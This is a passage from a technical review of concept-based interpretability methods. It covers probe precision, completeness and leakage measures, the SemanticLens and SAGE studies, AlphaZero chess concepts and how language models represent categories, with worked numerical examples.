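These scores are normalised average precision. Precision is the share of a probe's accepted images that have the concept, and average precision averages this share over stricter and looser cut-offs. Normalising treats all concepts as equally rare, here as if each bird attribute occurred in one image out of 200. Suppose a probe finds half of the images with an attribute and wrongly accepts a tenth of the others. Its normalised precision at that cut-off is 0.5 × 0.005 / (0.5 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.995), or 2.5%. If half of the images had the attribute,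 the same probe's precision would be 83%. A concept with a score of 2.3% can therefore be clearly decodable, although far less reliably than the species.

The comparison also favours the classes because their scores came from a network trained to recognise them, while each concept's score came from only a linear probe on a network trained for something else. Ramaswamy and colleagues tried representations from a scene classifier too and found no significant difference.

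Ramaswamy and colleagues then checked whether the concepts in actual explanations were among the easier ones. One method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, by five concepts that were all harder to learn: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). In each of ten randomly chosen scene classes, at least one of the five main concepts was harder to learn than the class. They conclude that explanations should only use concepts that are easy to learn. This may be too strict, since a network could recognise bathrooms reliably by combining several unreliable signs of toilets, showers and countertops. But a user who sees "toilet" in the explanation will probably overestimate how well the network detects toilets.

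The concepts that researchers find also depend on the images they use to search. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two labelled datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for an ice hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the datasets, probes reached an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, yet the vectors learned for the same concept from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. One likely reason is that a concept appears alongside different objects, and more or less often, in each dataset. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. A claim that a network represents "dog" is therefore incomplete unless it describes the images used to find the concept.

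### How many concepts people can use

A concept that the model represents is still of little use in an explanation if people can't recognise it or have too many others to consider. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people from an online work platform. Participants marked which concepts were present in an image, and a program used their answers to compute an explanation score for each of four classes. A comparison group received ten example images per class instead of concepts. The last column of the table shows how often the highest-scoring class, or the class the comparison group chose, matched the model's prediction.

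| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's class identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Most participants (82%) said they would like 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using at most 32. They base this limit on effort and preference, since the share of classes participants identified correctly barely changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody did the recognition task with more than 32. The participants also had little experience of machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. Even so, the 112 attributes in Koh and colleagues' bird model are far more than most people would want to read.

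The study also suggests that concepts helped little. Example images led to almost the same accuracy in less time, and the results varied widely between participants.

### Fine details in vision-language models

CLIP handles some kinds of fine detail better than others. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) tested how well CLIP's attention locates the right object in an image when the text mentions one of the object's attributes. CLIP did best with colour, followed by shape and material, and worst with size and position.

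CLIP's scores may also depend more on the object in a phrase than on the details describing it. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) compared the scores for plausible phrases, such as "a bird with a red beak", with those for absurd ones, such as a bird with blue wheels. It concludes that CLIP relies mainly on the overall label and little on the description. If so, the vector for "a bird with a red beak" mostly represents birds, and a test on CLIP's scores may identify "red beak" as important just because the photograph contains a bird.

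The image encoder may capture the details despite these results. CLIP often fails to match attributes to the right objects when an image contains several. However, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear probes could extract each object's attributes in two-object scenes from both the image and the text representations. The information isn't aligned between the two encoders, and a linear transformation of the text representations reduced the problem.

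Models have even more trouble with specialist vocabulary. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs with scientific names as classes, CLIP identifies only 3% of images correctly. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) argues that this is because CLIP's text encoder doesn't connect these names with what the species look like. Replacing each name with attributes selected using a few example images raised accuracy to 7.25%. That is still low, partly because most of the roughly 600 available attributes describe people.

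More recent models that converse about images also have trouble with fine distinctions. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) compared the models' answers in dialogue with what linear probes could recover from their visual representations. It found several causes for the failures. Some visual features don't separate the categories well enough, some category names are only weakly connected to their visual appearance, and the step that aligns images with text changes the features. Knowledge of rare categories is also uneven. When such a model gives a wrong answer about an unusual bird, the user can't tell which of these problems caused the error.

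### Expected and unexpected features of skin lesions

TCAV starts with a concept and looks for a direction. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* starts with the neurons instead:

1. For each neuron, the method collects the image patches that activate it most strongly.
2. A separate vision-language model turns these patches into vectors, whose average stands for the neuron.
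3. The user types a phrase, and the method finds the neurons whose vectors are most similar to the vector for that phrase. It subtracts the similarity to an empty phrase, to remove what all phrases have in common.
4. Another calculation estimates how much each neuron contributes to a prediction.

The researchers applied this to a network that distinguishes melanoma from other lesions, using a version of CLIP trained on skin images. Besides the blue-white veil, they found components for two other features dermatologists would expect: irregular streaks for melanoma and regular borders for benign lesions. They also found a component for red skin, which contributed strongly to the prediction "other", as did the plasters.

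The researchers tested how completely their search had located the unwanted concepts. They removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer because they matched red skin, rulers, plasters and similar artefacts, then tinted the test images red. Accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by over 20%. Either other neurons also encoded redness, or the tint disturbed other features that the network relied on. Only retraining the network on images with artificially added artefacts made it much less sensitive to them. A search for a concept's neurons may therefore miss some of the places where the network encodes it.

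A search can also fail to find a neuron for a concept. In a network trained on everyday photographs, the researchers found more than a hundred neurons related to dogs, but none for Angus or Hereford, two breeds of cattle. They regard this as a gap in the network's knowledge that more training data might fill. But the network may instead spread the information over many neurons, or the vision-language model used for the matching may not connect the word "Hereford" with pictures of the breed.

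### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

The networks discussed so far learned from human labels or captions, which may have taught them human concepts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines whether the network nevertheless represents concepts that chess players use.

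Each concept was a function of the chess position, such as one that returns 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Some functions came from Stockfish 8, a chess program that scores positions with a hand-written formula based on features such as material (the value of the pieces), mobility and king safety. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 more, for features such as forks and pins. The functions compute the labels exactly, so there are no annotation errors, but a formula for "king safety" still depends on its programmer's judgement.

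The positions came from 100,000 human games. For every concept, the researchers trained a linear probe at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during its million training steps. They used a penalty that favored sparse probes, which use only a few of a layer's 16,384 numbers. As controls, they trained some probes directly on the board input and others to predict random numbers.

Many concepts became easier to decode after about 32,000 training steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Probes could barely decode the overall Stockfish score early on, but from 64,000 steps onwards, probes in the second half of the network explained over 75% of its variance. A second training run gave similar results.

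Concepts also differed in where the network represented them. Probes for whether the opponent threatened checkmate in one move became more accurate from layer to layer, which indicates that the network computes some of the opponent's possible replies. For threats in general and for differences in material, accuracy peaked at an early layer and then fell sharply. The network may use these concepts as intermediate results and then discard them, or it may encode them non-linearly in later layers.

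Some concepts were never usefully decodable, often ones about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty may be responsible, because there are more pawns than other pieces and a probe has to combine information from many squares. Their negative results are therefore less conclusive than their positive ones.

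McGrath and colleagues used the values of these concepts to predict the network's assessment of each position. Material was the main predictor early in training, while king safety and mobility became important much later. This is evidence of statistical dependence, but they say their methods don't establish causation.

### Similar concepts with different boundaries

A probe that explains over 75% of the variance in the Stockfish score indicates that AlphaZero's network encodes something similar to that score. The probe's errors can show whether the network's concept has the same definition. McGrath and colleagues examined the test positions with the largest 0.05% of errors. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen.

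Both programs evaluate who is ahead, but they search in different ways, which explains the pattern. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for a capture that is about to happen, because the program searches further ahead whenever pieces are being exchanged. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for pending captures. If Black is about to lose the queen, Stockfish's formula can rate the position as level while AlphaZero's representation resembles that of a position White is winning.

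Most prediction errors are probably less informative, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the method is easy to apply elsewhere. For example, a skin-lesion model could encode a property that matches a dermatologist's "irregular border" in nine lesions out of ten but differs whenever hair crosses the edge. The probe's average accuracy would be high, but sorting the images by the size of the error and looking for what the worst ones have in common could reveal the difference.

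### Categories and typical members

People group things into categories and regard some members as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models organise words in the same way. They compared more than 40 models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, against ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychological studies of the 1970s. They needed access to internal representations, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

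For the first test, the k-means algorithm sorted the models' representations of the words into as many groups as there were human categories. A score called adjusted mutual information measured how closely these groups matched the human categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The score averaged about 0.45 at the input layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

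The second test compared human ratings of how typical an item is of its category, such as how typical a robin is of birds, with the cosine similarity between the item's vector and the category's. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models, although one BERT model reached 0.38. The layers that best separated the categories tended to have the lowest correlations with the human ratings.

Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than it looks, because it relies on cosine similarity, and a model could encode how typical an item is of its category in other ways. A probe trained on human typicality ratings might recover this information from the same vectors.

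They also argue that models compress information more efficiently than people do. They score a grouping by adding two quantities, and a lower total is better. One is the mutual information between items and groups, which is low when there are few large groups. The other is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The models' groupings scored better than the human categories at every number of groups. However, the models' groupings come from k-means, which chooses groups to make these distances small in the model's own space. People formed their categories without seeing that space, so we would expect the human categories to score worse even if the model represented all of them faithfully.

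### Concepts that a language model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, separates the concepts a model can name from the rest of its processing. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token (a word or part of a word), the researchers calculated how a small change in the model's internal state affects the chance that the model produces that token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts, which gave one direction per token at each layer. They use the term "J-space" for the states that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

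To measure how much of a concept lies in the J-space, researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and recorded the model's internal state. They then subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. The J-space typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

This small part largely determined what the model reported. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a member of a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they swapped part of the chosen item's vector for the same part of another item's vector. Swapping only the J-space parts put the new item among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the other parts, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also blocked any route back into the J-space.

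The model can also use a property without its name appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked the model to continue a text in which the next word had to be an adjective, it produced one, but "adjective" was not among the leading tokens in the J-space. When they asked for the part of speech instead, the label appeared there at three positions in the same text. According to Anthropic, the model's developer, Claude still interacted normally when the researchers prevented it from using the J-space, but it lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

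The result of testing a concept therefore depends on which output the user measures. A vector for "adjective" might strongly affect which word comes next but barely affect whether the model says the word "adjective". Asking a model which concepts it used is also an unreliable way to list them all.

The researchers derived the concept vectors from named concepts, so the other 93% of a vector doesn't measure how much the model represents that people can't name. People have a word for adjectives even when the model isn't ready to produce it. The method also assigns directions only to single tokens, so it can miss concepts whose names need several tokens, although the researchers describe extensions for these.

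### Shared concepts or concepts without words

Some researchers expect capable models to develop concepts that people would recognise. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that different models' representations are becoming more alike because fewer representations are suitable for many tasks than for one, which leaves models that can do more with fewer ways to differ. In a related argument about natural abstractions, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth claims that most details of a system have no noticeable effect far away from it, and that a short summary captures what does. The temperature and pressure of a gas, for example, are useful to an observer who knows nothing about the individual molecules. Wentworth expects many kinds of minds, including human ones, to learn the same summaries.

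AlphaZero is better evidence for this view than the language models are, because it had no human games to copy. A language model that groups robins with sparrows may have learned the category from text that people wrote. In Shani and colleagues' study, Word2Vec and GloVe, much simpler methods from the 2010s that learn from which words occur together, also came close to the best agreement with human categories. However, unlike photographs and medical images, chess has rules that define concepts such as captures and checkmate, and AlphaZero's input lists the pieces by type, so some of the concepts it shares with people come from the game itself.

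Similarity between models also doesn't imply similarity to people, because two networks could share a concept that no person uses. A study that probes only for human concepts can show which of them a model represents, but not how much else it represents.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect a larger mismatch. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a communication problem. They propose inventing words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for precise human concepts that people want to teach machines. A useful new word should be general enough to apply in many contexts and specific enough to convey precise information. To demonstrate this, they created one word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that produces more varied ones.

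The demonstration supports the method more than the premise that models have concepts people lack, because people already have the concepts of length and variety that the two words express. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) gives more direct evidence for the premise. It extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that were new compared with human games, and taught them to four leading grandmasters through puzzles instead of words.

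One reply to Hewitt and colleagues is that a concept without a word may still be easy to describe. The SemanticLens study compared two versions of an image network. The version with less training used a single mop-like concept to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white, corded coat. English has no word for that category, but "looks like a mop" describes it well enough. The version with more training had a separate concept for the dog, so its concepts were closer to the classes people had defined for its training.

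The same study examined components that matched none of the phrases on the researchers' list for the class "ox". In the images that activated these components, the researchers recognised Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which have everyday names but were missing from the list. This evidence is one-sided, however, because people looking through images can only report patterns they recognise. A component that seems to respond to unrelated things might combine several ordinary concepts, or it might represent one that people have yet to learn.

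## How can one tell whether a concept list is enough to explain the model?

The SemanticLens researchers' phrases for "ox" left out palm trees and watermarks. Such omissions can also change the test results for the concepts that are on the list.

Suppose a model's score for "malignant" equals U, the irregularity of the lesion's border, and U has variance 1. The user's list contains two other concepts. The score for "asymmetry" is Z₁ = U + E, where E is independent noise that also has variance 1. The score for "hair", Z₂, is independent of U and E. With enough images, a conditional test will find that asymmetry is important given hair, and Z₁ explains half of the variance in the prediction. The user then adds "irregular border", with the score U. Asymmetry is now unimportant, because U already determines the prediction. Both results are correct, because a conditional test measures only what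 a concept adds to the other concepts on the list.

Leaving one concept off the list can also hide the importance of another. Suppose the score is high whenever a lesion and the skin around it differ in colour. Half of the lesions are dark and, independently, half of the patients have dark skin. Half of the dark lesions then get a high score, and so do half of the pale ones, so "dark lesion" is independent of the prediction. If the user adds "dark skin" to the list, the conditional test detects that "dark lesion" is important.

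In the border example, half of the variance remains unexplained, which suggests that the list is missing something. Importance tests don't report this figure, so the user has to measure it separately.

### Completeness

Completeness is the degree to which a concept list suffices to reproduce a model's outputs. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure of it in 2020:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance).

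Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, random guessing is right 10% of the time, and the best predictor based on the concept scores is right 74% of the time. Completeness is then (74 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.8. To get the accuracy from concept scores, Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network to turn the scores back into a representation, from which the model's original head makes the prediction.

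Completeness depends on the task as well as the list. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a version of CLIP that predicts only through concepts. One added layer turns an image's representation into concept scores, and another does the same for a phrase such as a class name. The model then chooses the class whose scores best match the image's. With a general-purpose list of 15,000 concepts and no training on the test datasets, it correctly classified 95.3% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, against 96.2% for ordinary CLIP. On the CUB bird photographs, it scored 36.3%, against 62.3% for ordinary CLIP. By the formula above, the list's completeness is 0.99 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.58 for the 200 bird species in CUB. Shi and colleagues suggest that the list may lack the attributes that distinguish similar birds.

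The formula compares accuracies, so it doesn't measure how often the two predictions agree. In the example with 90% and 74%, the concept-based predictor could agree with the model on anything from 64% to 84% of images, depending on how many mistakes they share. Even with a completeness of 1, where both are right 90% of the time, they could disagree on 20% of images. This matters to a user who wants to explain the model's errors, because the concept-based predictor could match the model's accuracy without making any of the same mistakes.

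### Bounds on what a list can miss

Kůr and colleagues compare the concept-based predictions with the model's outputs instead of the correct answers. Their analysis requires a decoder, a function that turns the concept scores back into an approximate representation ĥ. They define three errors, each a root mean square (the square root of the average squared difference) over a population of images:

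- The reconstruction error compares the representation h with ĥ.
- The fidelity error compares the model's output g(h) with g(ĥ), the output of the same head after reconstruction.
- The completeness error compares g(h) with the best approximation that any function of the concept scores can give.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The first inequality holds because decoding the scores and then applying the head is one function of the scores, and the best such function does at least as well. The second uses the head's Lipschitz constant L: if h and ĥ are a distance r apart, the head's outputs for them differ by at most L × r. Squaring this bound, averaging over all images and taking the square root gives the result.

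In the earlier toy space, the head gave "malignant" the weights (1, −0.5, 2). For a single linear output, L is the length of the weight vector, which here is √5.25, or about 2.29. Suppose the user has two concepts whose scores equal the first two entries of the representation. The decoder copies these and sets the third entry to 0, its average. If the third entry has a standard deviation of 0.3, the reconstruction error is 0.3 and the bound is 2.29 × 0.3 = 0.69. The actual fidelity error is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, because the head multiplies the third entry by 2. If the third entry were a function of the first two, a better decoder could recover it, and the completeness error would be zero.

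The bound can be much looser than this in practice. Kůr and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50 with five methods that automatically find 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer, and about a tenth at an earlier cut, because the reconstruction errors lay mostly in directions that have little effect on the head's output. A small reconstruction error therefore guarantees a nearly complete list if L is also small, but a large error doesn't show that the list is incomplete.

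The fidelity error was a much better guide. When the researchers trained other functions to predict the outputs from the same scores, they reduced the error by at most about 9%. Nobody can try every function, so the true completeness error could still be lower.

The bounds don't apply directly to a user's concept vectors, because methods such as TCAV have no decoder. The user could add one by training a regression that predicts the representation from the concept scores. The bounds also apply only to the population of images on which the user measured the errors, and they don't show that anyone can understand the concepts, as Kůr and colleagues acknowledge.

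### Complete lists of meaningless concepts

A list of random vectors can be perfectly complete. Suppose a feature space has two dimensions and the model's prediction is 3h₁ + h₂. A user labels the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) "stripes" and "wheels", although they represent neither. The scores are Z₁ = h₁ + h₂ and Z₂ = h₁ − h₂. A linear predictor with weights 2 and 1 on these scores gives 2Z₁ + Z₂ = 3h₁ + h₂, which is the model's prediction.

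The same happens in any number of dimensions. If a representation has 512 entries, 512 random vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. One can then recover the representation from its 512 scores by solving a system of linear equations, so the scores preserve all the information that any head could use, whatever names the vectors are given.

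If the 512 entries of a representation are uncorrelated and have equal variance, k random vectors account on average for k/512 of the variance of a linear prediction. For 170 vectors, that is about a third. The entries of real representations are usually correlated, however, so fewer vectors can be enough. For example, if a representation varies along only 100 directions, 100 random vectors are enough to recover it.

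This explains how random vectors could reach competitive accuracy in the study by Schmalwasser and colleagues. Shi and colleagues likewise note, citing Yan and colleagues (2023) and Srivastava and colleagues (2024), that with enough concepts a linear classifier can recover the original predictions even from random projections. Completeness is therefore informative only when compared with a control. The user can replace the concept vectors with the same number of random ones, or the phrases with unrelated phrases, and repeat the measurement. If completeness barely falls, the original completeness came from the number of scores and not from the concepts.

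### Leakage

Leakage is information in concept scores that goes beyond what the concepts' names say. It can make even a list with a single concept look complete. Suppose half of all lesions are malignant, half have an irregular border, and the two properties agree in 80% of lesions. A model that diagnoses every lesion correctly gives the following scores for "irregular border":

| Lesion | Share of lesions | Score for "irregular border" |
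|---|---|---|
| Irregular border, malignant | 40% | 0.9 |
| Irregular border, benign | 10% | 0.8 |
| Regular border, malignant | 10% | 0.2 |
| Regular border, benign | 40% | 0.1 |

The score separates irregular from regular borders perfectly, since every irregular border scores above 0.5 and every regular one scores below. But the small differences between 0.9 and 0.8 and between 0.2 and 0.1 also reveal the diagnosis. A flexible predictor that receives the exact scores diagnoses every lesion correctly, so the list has a completeness of 1. If the predictor receives only yes-or-no border labels, it can be right at most 80% of the time, and completeness is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6.

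One check for leakage is to measure completeness with the concept scores and again with human labels for the same concepts. A large gap suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because yes-or-no labels also discard legitimate information. For example, a very irregular border may be a stronger sign of cancer than a slightly irregular one. Mistakes in the labels also widen the gap.

The risk grows with the amount of information each concept can carry. Some bottleneck models represent a concept with a vector instead of a single number, and Kůr and colleagues note that these vectors can retain predictive information beyond whether the concept is present.

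Srivastava and colleagues limited the number of effective concepts, meaning how many concepts a prediction can rely on. If 512 entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, five random vectors account for only about 1% of the variance of a linear prediction, so random concepts are much less useful under a strict limit. Shi and colleagues compared five bottleneck models with a limit of five. Average accuracy on four image datasets ranged from 18.9% to 71.1%, and the weakest model classified only 3.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly. However, the limit doesn't prevent leakage within a single score, so the border detector above would pass.

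A long list can also be redundant. Shi and colleagues' ImageNet model reached 81.7% accuracy with 4,751 concepts. When they retrained it with 2,000 of these chosen at random, accuracy was still 80.0%, and with the 2,000 ranked most relevant to the class names, it was 80.4%. The choice of concepts mattered much more for short lists. On the bird photographs, accuracy was 38.6% with the 50 highest-ranked concepts and 10.9% with 50 random ones. High accuracy with thousands of concepts is therefore weak evidence that any particular one belongs on the list.

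### Does the displayed explanation add up?

A concept list may contain enough information to reproduce the model's output even when the explanation given to the user does not. An explanation typically shows an image's concept scores and the importance of each concept. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that a reader should be able to get from these numbers to the prediction with a simple calculation. If the calculation requires a large neural network, that network also needs explaining.

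Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each concept score by the concept's importance for a class and adds up the results. It compares these sums with the model's scores for all classes, both directly and after converting each set into probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the model gives "benign" 90% and "malignant" 10%, and the explanation implies 70% and 30%, the error is 0.2.

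Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF and two older measures on explanations whose quality they knew. One older measure, from Yeh and colleagues, trains a network with about a million parameters. The other comes from ICE, a method for finding concepts automatically. The perfect explanation used the weights of the model's own final layer as concept vectors and importances. The researchers then randomised the importances, and then the vectors too. The table shows how often the class predicted from the explanation matched the model's, and SURF's probability error.

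| Explanation | Yeh and colleagues: same class | ICE: same class | SURF: same class | SURF: probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.86 |
| Random importances and vectors | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.88 |

Yeh and colleagues' measure gave the random explanation a far better score than the perfect one. ICE's measure doesn't use importances, so it detected the random vectors but not the random importances. The explanation in the middle row scored 97.5% on matching the top class but was badly wrong about the probabilities, so matching the top class isn't enough.

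This check suits SURF because the perfect explanation has the same linear form as SURF's own calculation. For the same reason, SURF works only at a network's final layer. It also keeps the importances as given, so a poor result may be due to wrong importances rather than a missing concept. Refitting the weights on the same scores would help distinguish the two.

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that find concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. On photographs of objects, the probability errors ranged from 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder to 0.93. ICE's explanations matched the model's top class for 98.9% of images but had a probability error of 0.63. For some methods, adding concepts barely helped or made the results worse. Three of the methods, including ICE, can reproduce the outputs in full only by adding a remainder that has no interpretation. When a user completes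 any concept list with an unnamed remainder, reproducing the outputs in full likewise doesn't show how much the named concepts explain.

### Keeping and removing concepts

One can also check an explanation by removing the concepts it ranks highest and seeing whether the prediction changes. Kumar and Ahuja consider such tests unreliable for ordinary networks because the removal can be incomplete, damage other concepts or produce unrealistic representations. Erasure experiments are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

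These objections are weaker for a bottleneck model, whose predictions depend only on the concept scores. Shi and colleagues ranked the concepts for each ImageNet photograph by their contribution to the prediction. They then kept or removed the top three and compared the result with doing the same to three random concepts that had also contributed positively.

| Change to the scores | Top three concepts | Three random contributing concepts |
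|---|---|---|
| Keep only these | 79.2% correct | 54.9% correct |
| Remove these | 12.9% correct | 47.8% correct |

The unchanged model was right 81.7% of the time, so three concepts were nearly always enough to preserve its accuracy. Some of the difference from random concepts follows from the design, because the contributions in this model add up to the class score, and removing the largest terms changes a sum the most. The test also doesn't show whether the scores represent the concepts they are named after, since random vectors with invented names could pass it too.

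To check the concept names, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the name of a bird concept and two groups of images, those with the highest scores for the concept and random ones, without revealing which group was which. For 60 randomly chosen concepts, GPT-4o judged that the concept was present in 67% of the high-scoring images and 31% of the random ones. The scores are clearly related to the concept names, but according to GPT-4o, a third of the high-scoring images didn't show the concept.

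In another experiment, the researchers raised the score of every concept that an object detector had found in the image. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on the bird photographs. When they shuffled the labels and so raised the wrong scores, accuracy fell to 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on the bird photographs. They conclude that the benefit depends on the names matching the scores.

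The gain may have another cause. For the training images, the detector had searched only for concepts on the list for the image's correct class. If the researchers labelled the test images the same way, the labels contained information about the answer. This effect can be large. In a separate analysis, removing the scores of all concepts the detector had not searched for raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%, without adding any information about what was visible in the image. Shuffling the labels destroys both this information about the answer and the match between names and scores, so the control can't separate the two explanations.

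### Predicting the representation from the concepts

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of an ordinary probe. Their encoding probe predicts the representation from a list of concepts:

1. The researchers label each input for every concept on the list, without using the model.
2. A linear regression predicts all entries of the representation from these labels.
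3. On new inputs, they measure the unexplained variance, which is the share of the representation's variance that the regression fails to predict.
4. They remove one concept, or a group of related ones, and fit the regression again. The increase in unexplained variance is what that concept contributes beyond the others.

The result of step 3, like ICON's unexplained share, shows how much of a layer the concept list leaves out. The labels come from outside the model, so they can't contain the kind of leakage that affects concept scores.

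Shen and colleagues applied the method to wav2vec2, a speech model, with labels for sound properties, speech sounds, speaker, grammar and word meaning. At every layer, removing the speech sound labels increased the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker labels did, even though ordinary probes identified the speaker more accurately. The probes reached 94.5% accuracy for the speaker and 70.3% for the speech sound, each at its best layer.

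The difference was even greater in a version of the model that the researchers trained to recognise speakers. A probe could still decode speech sounds from its last layers better than by guessing the most common sound, but the speech sounds contributed almost nothing to the encoding probe. Without the speaker labels, the encoding probe explained hardly any of the variance. A concept can therefore be decodable even if it accounts for a negligible part of the representation.

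Removing one concept at a time can understate its contribution. If two concepts always occur together, removing either one changes nothing, because the other provides the same information. Shen and colleagues therefore also removed concepts in groups. They warn that a group described by many numbers has an advantage over one described by few, and that a linear regression can miss non-linear relationships.

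The unexplained variance also doesn't measure completeness, because the head may ignore most of what varies in the representation. Suppose a representation has two independent entries with variances of 99 and 1, and the head uses only the second. A list that determines only the first entry leaves 1% of the variance unexplained but contains no information about the prediction. A list that determines only the second entry is complete, even though it leaves 99% of the variance unexplained.

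Combining the encoding probe with the approach of Kůr and colleagues avoids this problem. The probe's regression acts as a decoder, turning concept labels into an approximate representation. The user can pass that representation through the model's head and compare the output with the original. The bounds still hold, because their proof doesn't require the concept values to come from the model. The resulting fidelity error shows how much of the model's behaviour the named concepts can account for without leakage, although a better decoder might reduce the error.

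### A list of 25 concepts for cancer slides

*SAGE* (Lamane, Diab and colleagues, 2026), a tool for pathologists, shows how these checks apply to a real list. It explains models that use microscope slides of tumours to predict how long cancer patients will survive. Its 25 concepts, compiled with a pathologist's guidance, include necrosis (dead tissue), lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) and angiogenesis (the growth of blood vessels). CONCH, a vision-language model for pathology, scores every patch of a slide on each concept. SAGE averages the scores over the slide, giving more weight to the patches on which the survival model relies most. It then correlates each concept's average with predicted survival across patients.

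To test whether the list was sufficient, the researchers trained a second survival model on the concept scores alone. They measured accuracy with the C-index, which is roughly the probability that, of two patients, the one predicted to live longer does. Guessing gives 0.5. Both the original model and the concept-based one averaged 0.625 across seven types of cancer, which gives the concept list a completeness of 1 by the earlier formula.

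This result is less conclusive than it seems because the second model received 550 scores per patch, not 25. Lamane and colleagues wrote each of the 25 concepts into 22 sentence templates and gave the model a separate score for each sentence. Different wordings of one concept may carry different information, and 550 directions could preserve much of a representation whatever the words mean. Running the test with 25 unrelated words in the same templates would show how much of the accuracy depends on the concepts.

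One comparison suggests that whether a concept list is sufficient can depend on the encoder as well as the number of scores. The same concepts performed much worse with MUSK, another pathology model, than with CONCH. For kidney cancer, MUSK's C-index was 0.595 with the concept scores and 0.740 with its full representations, a completeness of 0.40. With CONCH, the figures were 0.760 and 0.774, a completeness of 0.95. Lamane and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model aligns images with text.

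The equal averages also hide differences between cancers. The concept-based model did better for bladder cancer (0.584 against 0.531) and worse for a type of brain tumour (0.633 against 0.669), although results varied a lot between repetitions. The two models may rely on different features. Comparing their predictions for each patient would test this more directly.

Lamane and colleagues warn that the default list may miss features that are subtle or specific to one cancer, and they encourage users to change it. One of their results shows why a concept's name may not be the right explanation. Hypercellularity, an unusually high density of cells, had the second-strongest association with longer predicted survival, although it can be a sign of a fast-growing tumour. The researchers found dense groups of immune cells in high-scoring patches, which could explain the favourable association. Lymphocytes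 were already on the list, but SAGE correlates each concept with the prediction separately, so it can't show whether hypercellularity adds information beyond lymphocytes. That would require a conditional test and a list that describes the immune cells well enough.

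## How can the most informative named concepts be chosen for a task?

Lamane and colleagues compiled their 25 concepts with a pathologist. An algorithm can instead choose a list from a large vocabulary by measuring how much information the concepts carry. A concept can be informative about the correct answer, the model's prediction or the model's errors, so the best list depends on which of these the user cares about.

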